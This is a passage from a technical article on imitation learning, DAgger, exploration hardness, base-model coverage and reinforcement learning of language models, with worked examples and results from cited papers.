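or about 4.7 in a sequence of 100.

### Labelling the states that the learner reaches

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed interactive remedies, and with Gordon they added a simpler one, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the records.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
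3. The learner adds these labels to its dataset, retrains on everything, and returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time so a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach. After the last round, the final policy is the one that did best in validation.

Whether this makes the loss linear depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare episodes in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. Letting the learner act for one more step adds at most $u$ times the chance that it errs at that step. Summing over all the steps gives a total loss of at most

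$$u\,\epsilon H,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. If a driver who drifts towards the verge can steer back at a cost of one point, the example with 100 steps has a bound of 0.1. If the road runs along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

The two error rates differ, and the new one may be harder to keep low because DAgger needs some policy that agrees with the expert across all the states the learner visits in training, including those it reaches by mistake. Ross and colleagues prove that the number of rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to $uH$. The expert must be available in every round, but not after training.

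One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A human driver gave the demonstrations, and the learner was a linear rule that turned a small image into a steering angle. With plain copying, more laps of data brought no improvement, because the laps were similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each.

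In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles because it had no data on how to get out. DAgger's learner got stuck in the same places, but it received labels for them and learned to jump free. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where each prediction serves only as a hint for the next letter: plain copying got 83.6 per cent of characters right and DAgger got 85.5 per cent.

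### When plain copying is enough

The quadratic bound motivated many interactive methods, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that copying often needs far fewer demonstrations than the bound suggests.

Suppose the learner chooses among a million deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks one that matches every action in 1,000 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert in 2 per cent of episodes would match all the demonstrations with probability $0.98^{1000}$, about two in a billion. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any policy this bad matches them all is less than one per cent. The learner's choice therefore almost certainly follows the expert exactly in at least 98 per cent of episodes. Even if it earns no reward in the others, it loses at most 2 per cent of the total reward, whether an episode has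 100 steps or 10,000.

The older analysis uses the same demonstrations to show that the copier errs in at most about 2 per cent of steps. Multiplying by $H^2$ gives an upper bound of 200 points on the loss, although only 100 points can be lost. Both bounds are correct, but the older one allows for errors in many more episodes than the data permit.

The general theorem also covers policies that act partly at random. The learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which adds up $\log(1/p)$ for the probability $p$ that it gave to each of the expert's actions. Developers use the same loss to pretrain language models. If the expert itself doesn't act at random, the total reward is at most $R$, and there are $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, then after $n$ demonstrations the copier loses at most on the order of

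$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The length of the task, $H$, affects the loss only through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If each step is worth up to one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly with $H$. But if the learner needs a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with $H$, and the loss is quadratic again. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of policies per step, and it assumes that no single action changes the total by more than about a point.

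| Expert and learner | Loss from copying | Loss with an interactive expert |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps, expert not random | $H/n$ | No better in general |
| A separate rule for each step, expert not random | $H^2/n$ | $H/n$ |
| One rule for all steps, expert partly random | $\sqrt{H/n}$ | No better in general |

"No better in general" means that there are tasks on which every learner fails, interactive or not. Foster and colleagues built one with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Most practical systems use the same network at every step, so the top and bottom rows are the relevant ones.

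These guarantees hold only if the expert's policy is among the candidate policies. If the closest candidate still errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, the loss can again grow like $\epsilon H^2$. This may be why copying failed in the racing game, where a linear rule was used to imitate a human driver.

An interactive expert can also help for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task. The expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple rule corrects any mistake at the second step. A learner that only copies demonstrations has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few episodes. In another example, one state reveals which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never visits it, and neither does DAgger, because it only follows its current policy. A learner that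 deliberately visits that state can identify the expert's policy almost at once.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copying an expert worked about as well on long episodes as on short ones. It got worse with length on a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also need a more complicated expert.

### Paying for labels one state at a time

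The comparison changes if the expert doesn't have to label whole episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, studied a version of DAgger in which the learner performs an episode, asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state from it, and updates immediately. After $N$ labels, the learner's loss is at most on the order of $uH\log|\Pi|/N$.

If one error lowers the total reward by at most one point, and the total can reach $H$ points, then one expert label from each of $n$ of the learner's own episodes gives about the same guarantee as $n$ complete demonstrations. For a task with 100 steps, that is a hundredth as many labels. Requesting labels therefore takes less expert effort than collecting demonstrations, as long as each requested label takes much less than 100 times the effort of one demonstrated step. This calculation doesn't count the burden of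 running the learner's episodes, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real road.

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots, with 1,000 steps per episode. On several of them, the interactive learner used half as many labels as the learner that copied demonstrations and performed as well or better. Its advantage was smaller on the easier robots.

In one artificial task, neither demonstrations nor questions to the expert work well alone. The expert walks along the edge of a cliff and now and then strays onto a safe slope, from which it returns. A wrong step on the edge is fatal, while a wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A learner that only copies the demonstrations learns the edge, but it has no data on the rest area and gets trapped there. A learner that starts with no demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff, so it takes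 a long time to learn even the edge. One that starts with demonstrations of the edge can walk it safely, reach the rest area, and ask the expert how to leave. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, copying did poorly even when the demonstrations covered 80 per cent of the slope.

### Actions on a continuous scale

The guarantee for copying is based on the number of episodes in which the copier matches the expert exactly. If an action is a steering angle or a motor torque, the copier will almost never match it exactly, so every episode contains small errors. How well the copier performs then depends on whether these errors shrink or grow.

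Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die out quickly, both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. In their tasks, the imitator's loss over $H$ steps can be about $1.05^H$ times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, that multiplier is about 130.

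The proof uses two environments that look identical in the demonstrations. In one setting of the construction, each step multiplies a deviation that the demonstrations never include by $1.5 + a$ in one environment and by $-0.875 + a$ in the other, where $a$ is the strength of the copier's reaction to it. The expert knows which environment it is in and picks the $a$ that makes the factor zero. Because the copier doesn't know, it needs one value of $a$ that works in both environments, but no value keeps both factors between $-1$ and $1$. The best compromise makes them $1.1875$ and $-1.1875$, so a deviation grows about 31-fold in 20 steps. A copier that took no action at all would be safe, but it would not be imitating the expert. In one of the environments, copying the expert's visible actions cancels an effect that would otherwise have damped the deviation.

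The learner could tell the environments apart by causing one small deviation and watching what happens. Without such a test, neither offline reinforcement learning nor a different training loss helps, because the theorem covers any method that learns only from the expert's data. But the theorem applies only if the finished policy responds smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or the same kind everywhere. A policy with memory could run the test while performing the task. But if the system may be unstable when nobody acts, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in enough dimensions no policy of any kind avoids exponential growth in error.

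*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two remedies for this problem. The first is better demonstrations. If the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction, for example because someone adds noise to its actions, the policy can learn from the data how to correct deviations, and simple copying works. The second is action chunking, a common technique in robotics, which also helped in the paper's simulations. The policy commits to several actions at a time, such as four or eight, without looking at the state in between, so the system's natural stability can damp the errors.

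These are worst cases. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow this way. On the constructed task, however, the errors of ordinary copying grew so much that random actions did better.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A model that copies an expert can also fail because the expert knew something that the records leave out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades, without the trader's information, correctly learns that buying and selling are equally common and that a profit follows either one. When the model trades, it buys or sells at random and predicts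 a profit with certainty, but it profits only half the time.

A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the prediction is already perfectly accurate for the trader. A decision to buy is evidence that the stock will rise only when the trader makes it, not when the model does. Ortega and colleagues applied this distinction between observing an action and setting it by intervention to predictive models in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), and called the resulting errors delusions.

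A delusion can persist through any amount of contrary evidence. Suppose that the stock has a fixed hidden trend, and that its price moves with the trend on 60 per cent of days. The trader knows the trend $\theta$ and trades accordingly every day. A model that predicts the trader's records weighs each possible trend by

$$P(\theta)\prod_k P(a_k \mid \theta)\,P(o_k \mid \theta),$$

where $a_k$ is the action on day $k$ and $o_k$ is the price movement that follows. If the model happens to buy on the first day, the trend must be upward as far as it can tell, because the trader never buys in a falling market. It then buys every day, however often the price falls.

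The correction is to leave out the factors $P(a_k \mid \theta)$ for actions that the model chose itself. After four rises and six falls, the corrected model gives an upward trend a probability of 31 per cent, and it can change what it does. It doesn't need retraining, but it does have to act and observe the results.

Language models can fail in the same way. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that includes this name. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were known to have written the paper. However, delusions require hidden information of this kind, and *Shaking the foundations* concludes that they may not matter much in many domains.

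#### Labels, retraining and a universal imitator

*Shaking the foundations* proposes, as one remedy, that an expert with the hidden information supply the action it would have taken at each point in the learner's own history. DAgger does something close to this. The inputs include the learner's actions and the labels are the expert's, so the learner learns that its own past actions don't predict the expert's. The Mario experiment met the conditions for a delusion, since the planner could see the game's internal state and the learner's inputs included its last six actions, but Ross and colleagues didn't test whether a delusion occurred.

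Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own actions and their results, which needs no expert. A model retrained on its own trades learns that buying yields a profit only half the time. It still lacks the trader's information but stops acting as if it had it. However, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, warns that mixing a model's own actions with people's actions leads to wrong inferences. For example, if half the records of buying were the trader's old ones and half were the model's, the model would predict that buying yields a profit 75 per cent of the time.

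Retraining also corrects a related error, in which a model acts as if its later actions will be as poor as those in its data. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random, then acts by predicting what a winner would do. A quarter of the random players who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although if it started with a diamond it would choose two more and always win.

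After playing a diamond, it does better than the random players did. When it retrains on its own games and again predicts what a winner would do, the odds of a diamond on the first turn rise from 1:2 to 1:1. They double with each further retraining, reaching 256:1 after nine in total. Douglas and colleagues report a proof that repeated retraining removes delusions and leads to an optimal policy in the limit. They also found that retraining improved small networks that learned simple games, and they suggest that this is one reason language models become more capable when developers train them further on their own outputs.

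Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds the correction into the agent instead. The agent starts with a Solomonoff mixture of all programs that could generate a record of actions and observations. It updates the programs' weights on the world's responses but not on its own actions, and acts by following a program drawn at random according to those weights. Ortega proves that the agent makes only finitely many large departures from any computable behaviour it is supposed to imitate. The proof assumes that the world sometimes shows the agent the right continuation and sometimes requires the agent to produce it, so the agent keeps receiving demonstrations. Like Solomonoff's original mixture, this one isn't computable, so the result doesn't provide a practical method.

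Retraining a model on its own actions is practical, but it can only reinforce successes that occur. With twenty cards instead of three, random players would almost never choose all diamonds, and a model whose data contained no such game would not learn to start with a diamond.

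## When interaction is allowed and exploration is still hard

A learner may never see a success even when nothing limits how often it can act. Suppose a lock takes twenty moves, each left or right, and opens only after the one correct sequence. The lock shows no sign of progress before the last move. There are $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible sequences, and each failure rules out only one. A learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 attempts on average and may need over a million. A passive learner with a record of one successful attempt can open the lock on its first try.

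Unlike most of the separations so far, this one favours passive data over interaction. The barrier is statistical, so more computing power doesn't help the explorer. The locksmith could have produced the record without searching for the sequence, having set it in the first place.

The lock is hard because the learner sees no sign of partial success. In the chain where a wrong action ended the episode, a learner with a memory needed at most twenty-one attempts. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such a lock becomes easy if the learner can see when it has moved onto the "bad" chain of states, and constructs a version where it cannot. Each observation is randomly assigned to the good or the bad chain, so the learner cannot tell from an unfamiliar one which chain it is on. Only the final reward differs, arriving three times in four on the good chain and half the time on the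 bad one. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some locks with such observations remain hard even for a learner that can test any action from any observation, if all it knows at the start is a suitable set of candidate policies.

Easier practice tasks help, but someone has to supply them. *TorsionNet* (2020), which uses reinforcement learning to search for the shapes that molecules can take, analyses learning to open a lock of length $T$ after practice on progressively longer ones, starting with short locks. Random exploration then needs on the order of $T^3$ attempts instead of $2^T$. For twenty moves, ignoring constants, that is about 8,000 attempts instead of a million.

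Exploration can also be computationally hard. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) describes an environment built from a logical formula. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables, and each action flips one variable in the first clause that the assignment fails to satisfy. The agent learns almost nothing from the rewards unless it plays exponentially many times, so it has to solve the formula, and no known algorithm does that efficiently in the worst case.

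### Hidden states behind rich observations

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, asked whether exploration would still be hard if prediction were easy. The question matters because neural networks often predict well in practice, even on problems that are infeasible in theory. If a reinforcement learning task is hard only because it contains a hard prediction problem, we may learn little about what real systems can do from a proof that the task is hard.

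In a block Markov decision process, a small set of hidden states produces a much larger set of observations. For example, a robot in a building with ten rooms may never see the same camera image twice, but each image identifies the room the robot is in. The effect of a move depends only on the room. A decoding function maps images to rooms. A robot that knew this function would face an easy problem with ten states, but the robot has to learn the function from a set $\Phi$ of candidates.

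The number of episodes it needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states and with $\log|\Phi|$. With $2^{1000}$ candidates, the base-two logarithm is only 1,000, so the robot can gather enough data. But without further assumptions on $\Phi$, the running time of known methods grows with $|\Phi|$ itself, so the obstacle is computational.

### A two-step environment

Golowich and colleagues first illustrate their argument with an environment that has two hidden states, 0 and 1. An episode starts in a random state $b$. The agent sees an observation, chooses an action $a$, also 0 or 1, and moves to state $a+b$. All additions of bits here are modulo 2, so $1+1=0$. The observation from state $b$ is

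$$\bigl(u,\;\; u\cdot k+\eta+b,\;\; \mathrm{Enc}_k(b)\bigr),$$

where $k$ is a secret key, $u$ is a fresh random string, and $\eta$ is a random flip that equals 1 with probability $1/2-\delta$. The middle part is a noisy parity with the state added to it. The last part encrypts the state so that it can be recovered with the key. It consists of many more noisy parities, each with $b$ added, and anyone who knows $k$ can subtract the parities and take a majority vote.

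The explorer has to find a policy that reaches each final state about as reliably as possible. An agent that always plays 0, always plays 1 or flips a coin reaches state 0 half the time, while one that could read $b$ would reach it every time by playing $a=b$. The explorer therefore has to learn something about how observations depend on states.

Compare a passive learner that receives labelled observations. Each label is the hidden state, but wrong with probability $1/2-\varepsilon$. The learner adds the label to the middle part of the observation, which cancels $b$ and leaves $u\cdot k$ plus two independent flips. The result is wrong when exactly one of the flips is 1, which happens with probability

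$$\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)+\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right)\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)=\tfrac12-2\delta\varepsilon.$$

The explorer has no labels. It can only compare its two observations, which come from states $b$ and $a+b$. It knows $a$, so it can add the middle parts and cancel the state, but both observations carry the weak signal $\delta$. The error rate of the sum is

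$$\tfrac12-2\delta^2.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the labelled learner has to solve a parity problem with a noise rate of 0.495, and the explorer has to solve one with a noise rate of 0.4998, which is 25 times closer to one half. The number of examples needed to recognise the right key grows with the inverse square of the distance from one half, so the explorer needs about 625 times as many. The proof relies on the running time growing even faster than the number of examples.

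To show that the explorer has no better option, the proof turns any explorer into a solver for the noisier parity problem. The solver takes one example $(v,c)$ with noise rate $1/2-2\delta^2$ and chooses a random string $u'$ and a random bit $c'$. The pairs $(u',c')$ and $(u'+v,\,c'+c)$ then have exactly the distribution of the two middle parts when the action is 0. The solver shows the explorer the first pair, waits for its action, and adds that action to the second pair. It can run a whole episode this way without knowing the hidden state. The encrypted parts are harder to produce, but further examples at the same noise rate are enough.

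If the explorer finds a policy that reaches state 0 three-quarters of the time, the policy's actions match the hidden state equally often. The solver can use these actions as labels with noise rate $\varepsilon=0.25$ and recover the key by solving the easier, labelled problem. So if exploration were as easy as prediction, the noisier parity problem would be about as easy as the less noisy one.

### The full theorem and its restrictions

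The two-step environment separates prediction from exploration only under a demanding definition of exploration. Random play reaches each final state half the time, which is enough under the usual definition. Golowich and colleagues therefore built a longer environment in which random play fails. At each step, the agent tries to guess a new hidden bit, and the state records how many guesses have been right. With twenty steps, random play gets every guess right about once in a million episodes, as with the lock of twenty moves. But replaying the guesses from a successful episode doesn't help here, because the correct guesses change every episode and the agent has to work them out from its observations.

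Each observation now contains several noisy parities, and their flips are not independent. Dependent flips can make the problem easy. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge showed that if labels come in threes and exactly one in each three is wrong, a polynomial-time method finds the secret. But Golowich and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard as long as each flip is close to a fair coin even when the earlier flips in its batch are known.

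Let $H$ be the horizon, $A$ the number of actions and $S$ the number of hidden states. The theorem says that for every constant $C$ there is a family of block decision processes in which exploration takes longer than prediction by a factor of at least

$$(HAS\log|\Phi|)^C.$$

Here prediction means estimating labels with a mean squared error of at most $1/(HAS)^C$. If $HAS = 1{,}000$ and $C = 2$, exploration takes at least a million times as long as prediction. The gap can be any polynomial factor chosen in advance, but the theorem doesn't prove an exponential gap.

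It assumes that noisy parities are hard to learn at a noise rate extremely close to one half. For an $n$-bit secret the rate is $1/2-2^{-n/\log\log n}$, and the assumption is that no algorithm finds the secret in time $2^{cn/\log\log n}$, for any constant $c$. With $n=256$ and base-two logarithms, the distance from one half is about $2^{-85}$, far smaller than in the two-step example. No known algorithm is that fast, but researchers have tested this assumption less than the usual one, which is about noise rates such as one in ten.

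The theorem has several other restrictions:

- The explorer's task is to reach every hidden state about as often as possible, not to maximise a reward.
- Prediction is easy only on data that an agent in one of these environments could have collected, with labels that depend on the hidden state alone. Golowich and colleagues argue that this is fair, because an agent would rarely need predictions on anything else.
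- The assumption has to hold even against algorithms that receive a short piece of advice for each input length.
- The formal version also limits how many samples the two kinds of learner may use.

#### A perfect predictor with nothing to predict

A second theorem covers agents that do maximise a reward. The agent can call an oracle, a subroutine that solves any prediction problem the agent can set up from its own episodes. The agent chooses a policy for collecting observations and a rule for labelling them, and the oracle returns an accurate predictor. If certain pseudorandom functions withstand attacks that run for nearly exponential time, then for some constant $c>0$ there are environments where the agent still needs either running time of at least $2^{(HAS\log|\Phi|)^c}$ or an oracle whose error is at most the inverse of that number.

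The agent fails because it can't produce useful labels. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the agent can't learn to tell states apart by comparing the results of different actions. Any label it can feasibly compute is almost unrelated to the hidden state, so the best prediction is nearly constant. The oracle returns that constant, which the agent could have estimated without the oracle.

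This gap is much larger than the first one. It shows that a tool for ordinary prediction isn't enough for an efficient agent, but not that exploration takes longer than prediction, because prediction without the oracle is infeasible in these environments too. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents HOMER, an algorithm that is efficient with other tools, namely prediction from pairs of observations and a routine for choosing among policies. It was tested on a "diabolical combination lock" where random play earns the best reward with probability $10^{-100}$ and some wrong moves earn a small reward.

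### When exploration reduces to prediction

Golowich and colleagues list three cases in which an agent with a good predictor needs little else. In the first, the agent has a dataset that covers everything any policy could reach. It predicts the value of actions at the last step, uses those predictions to estimate values one step earlier, and continues back to the first step, solving one prediction problem per step. In the guessing environment, someone who held the key could produce such a dataset. A passive learner would then avoid the part of the task that makes exploration hard.

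An agent that knows a good exploratory policy is in much the same position, since it can collect the data itself. But it isn't enough for such a policy to exist. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that even then, for statistical reasons, an agent with no more episodes than the environment has features may lose reward in proportion to the number of episodes.

The second case is a task with a single decision, where random actions are enough to explore. The third is an environment where actions have no random effects on the hidden state. Suppose each move in the lock leads to one of two rooms, and the agent sees a new image of the room on each visit. It makes the first move at random many times and trains a predictor to guess the move from the image that follows. Left always leads to one room and right to the other, so the predictor learns to tell the rooms apart. The agent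 keeps one action sequence for each room and repeats the procedure at the next step, so it never tries all $2^{20}$ sequences.

#### Learning from video without actions

Passive data can help an agent learn its hidden states even without a record of the actions. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, report an earlier result by Dipendra Misra and others that a reasonable amount of video is enough in block decision processes. In general, video is not enough when the images also show something that changes over time by itself. For example, a video of a robot among pedestrians doesn't show which moving figure the agent will control.

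Levine and colleagues address this by comparing videos from two agents that behave differently. The pedestrians move the same way in both sets, so any systematic difference comes from what the agents control. In the simplest case, a classifier trained to guess which agent produced a frame learns to recognise the controllable state. The guarantee requires the two agents to differ at every controllable state, the data to cover all the states, and the agents' actions to have no random effects on them. They tested the method only on a toy problem.

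### What a base model already covers

A language model is pretrained before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't explore from scratch. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how much this helps. In the paper's setting, the learner receives prompts, generates answers and requests rewards for the answers it selects, perhaps from a program that checks proofs. It starts from the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and its target $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest reward after a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model.

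They measure coverage by

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. This is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance, so a larger number means worse coverage. If the target nearly always gives the correct proof and the base model gives it once in a million samples, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is about a million. If pretraining on records of similar proofs had raised that probability to one in a hundred, it would be about a hundred.

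#### Rewards and samples

Poor coverage doesn't have to increase the number of rewards needed. Tengyang Xie and others proposed XPO, a method that deliberately seeks informative answers. It needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rewards to come within $\epsilon$ of the target, where $d$ is the number of features that determine how the model can change. This bound doesn't depend on the base model's coverage. Online DPO, a more common method, trains on answers sampled from the current model. In the worst case, the number of rewards it needs grows with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, up to a limit set by the penalty.

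Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage does increase computation, which they measure by the number of answers the learner draws from the model. With enough features and a maximum reward of 1, any learner that asks for far fewer rewards than there are possible answers must draw at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\right\}$$

answers. For $\beta=0.05$, the second term is about 22,000. In the proof, a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The learner can keep sampling from the base model until this answer appears, or it can search through altered versions of the model for one that produces it more often. The number of versions it would have to try grows exponentially with $d$.

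SpannerSampling avoids the extra rewards but not the extra samples. The algorithm draws many pairs of answers from the base model and collects rewards only for pairs that differ in ways the earlier data don't cover. It then fits a reward model and uses it to filter further answers from the base model, ignoring its estimates where they are too uncertain. The number of rewards doesn't depend on coverage, but the number of samples is proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, which matches the lower bound up to other factors.

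Changing the training objective to encourage exploration can't achieve the same thing in general. Foster and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about how long logical problems take to solve, a method that asks for rewards only on answers drawn directly from a model in the class it is training can't be efficient in both the number of rewards it requests and the computation it uses. In their construction, almost every version of the model nearly always gives a useless answer. To find a version that doesn't, the learner has to satisfy a large share of the conditions in a hard logical formula. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by filtering the base model's answers.

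The algorithms apply to models in which only the last layer can change. Foster and colleagues call extending them to general, nonlinear models perhaps the most important question they leave open. Experiments are needed to determine how well actual base models cover good answers.

#### Exploring one step at a time

Coverage of whole answers can be poor even when the model does reasonably well at each step. If a base model picks the right move half the time at each of twenty steps, it produces the full sequence about once in a million attempts. At each step, though, the ratio of the target's probability to the base model's is at most 2. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, which explores from partly finished answers and needs resources that depend on this per-step ratio instead of the much larger ratio for whole answers.

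It needs the target policy to have a simple form at every step, in terms of features the learner can compute for each partial answer. The twenty-move lock can't meet this condition with only a few features, because if it did, a modest number of rewards would be enough to open it.

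## What the training of actual AI systems shows

Developers train most language models in two main stages, first pretraining on text that people wrote and then reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at tasks. Testing a model before and after each stage gives some evidence of what interaction adds, although the stages also use different amounts of computing power and different kinds of data.

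### What pretraining achieved

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned only by predicting the next word of internet text. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve verbal analogies if its prompt contained a few examples, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks.

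Gwern's explanation was that when data are varied enough, shortcuts such as memorisation become harder than learning a general method. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add. But internet text contains far more sums than that, so for a large enough network the simplest way to predict them all is to add. Text also contains so many slightly different tasks that a network predicts better by learning a general way to pick up tasks from examples than by learning each task separately. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how passive data could produce such broad abilities.

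Training GPT-3 took only about twice the computing power that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go than any person but could do nothing else. GPT-3 was trained on more varied data and acquired broader abilities, even though it never interacted with an environment during training.

Models with only pretraining still did poorly in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The paper attributes the poor results to the models being able only to recall and blend patterns from their training data. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before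 answering. Each puzzle already shows the solver everything it needs, so the models with only pretraining didn't do poorly for lack of a chance to experiment.

Pretrained models can also reason better than a single answer suggests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,048 answers to each of the hardest problems in a 2024 mathematics contest. They found that a pretrained model could write long, correct solutions in which it checked its own work, but seldom did.

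### Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration of what the second stage can add. It gave a pretrained model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with no worked solutions to copy. The model wrote several answers to each problem, a program checked them, and training made the successful answers more likely. DeepSeek reported that the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 71 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) at the first attempt, up from 15.6 per cent before this training.

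This counts as interaction, because the rewards depend on what the model writes. But for mathematics problems the interaction adds no data, because the training file already contains every problem and its answer, and the reward only indicates whether the model's answer matches the one in the file. A passive learner could be given the same file. The file lacks the reasoning that leads from each problem to its answer, so the model has to search for it by trial and error. The same is true of programming problems with fixed tests, since running a test is just more computation. In these cases, reinforcement learning overcomes a computational barrier rather than a statistical one.

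In 2025 Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested whether a language model has to learn from fresh attempts. They trained copies of one model on its own answers. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In the online version, the model kept writing new ones as it improved. Offline training helped, but clearly less than online training. Versions that refreshed the answers only from time to time did about as well as the fully online one, so the model needed several rounds of new answers but not constant interaction.

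A year earlier, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had also found that online training worked better than offline training when the reward came from a model of people's preferences. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the gap by itself. As in the tandem experiment, a likely reason is that offline data don't correct the learner's own mistakes, which change as it learns. A fixed dataset can't cover mistakes the model has only just started to make.

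### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue and colleagues asked whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An invented example with two problems shows why $k$ matters.

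| | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average solved in one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average solved within 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training makes this model about eight times as good at the first attempt, yet it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the reinforcement-trained versions solved more problems, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then solved more. On one benchmark, the largest pretrained model solved about 9 per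 cent more of the problems within 128 attempts. The results for programming and for problems with images were similar.

In the same study, one model's first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. With each of them, the trained model's first-attempt score remained more than 40 percentage points below the share the pretrained model could solve within 256 attempts.

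A pretrained model could score well on AIME problems by guessing many times, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the pretrained model had solved 25 of the hardest ones, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 out of 25. They checked only a handful of AIME problems. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

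Their results fit the theory of base-model coverage, in which the number of attempts needed to find a good answer depends on how often the pretrained model already produces one. Suppose training draws eight answers per problem, and the model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts. The chance that at least one of the eight is correct is about 0.8 per cent. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, the model learns by comparing its answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing from that problem if all eight fail.

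#### The replies

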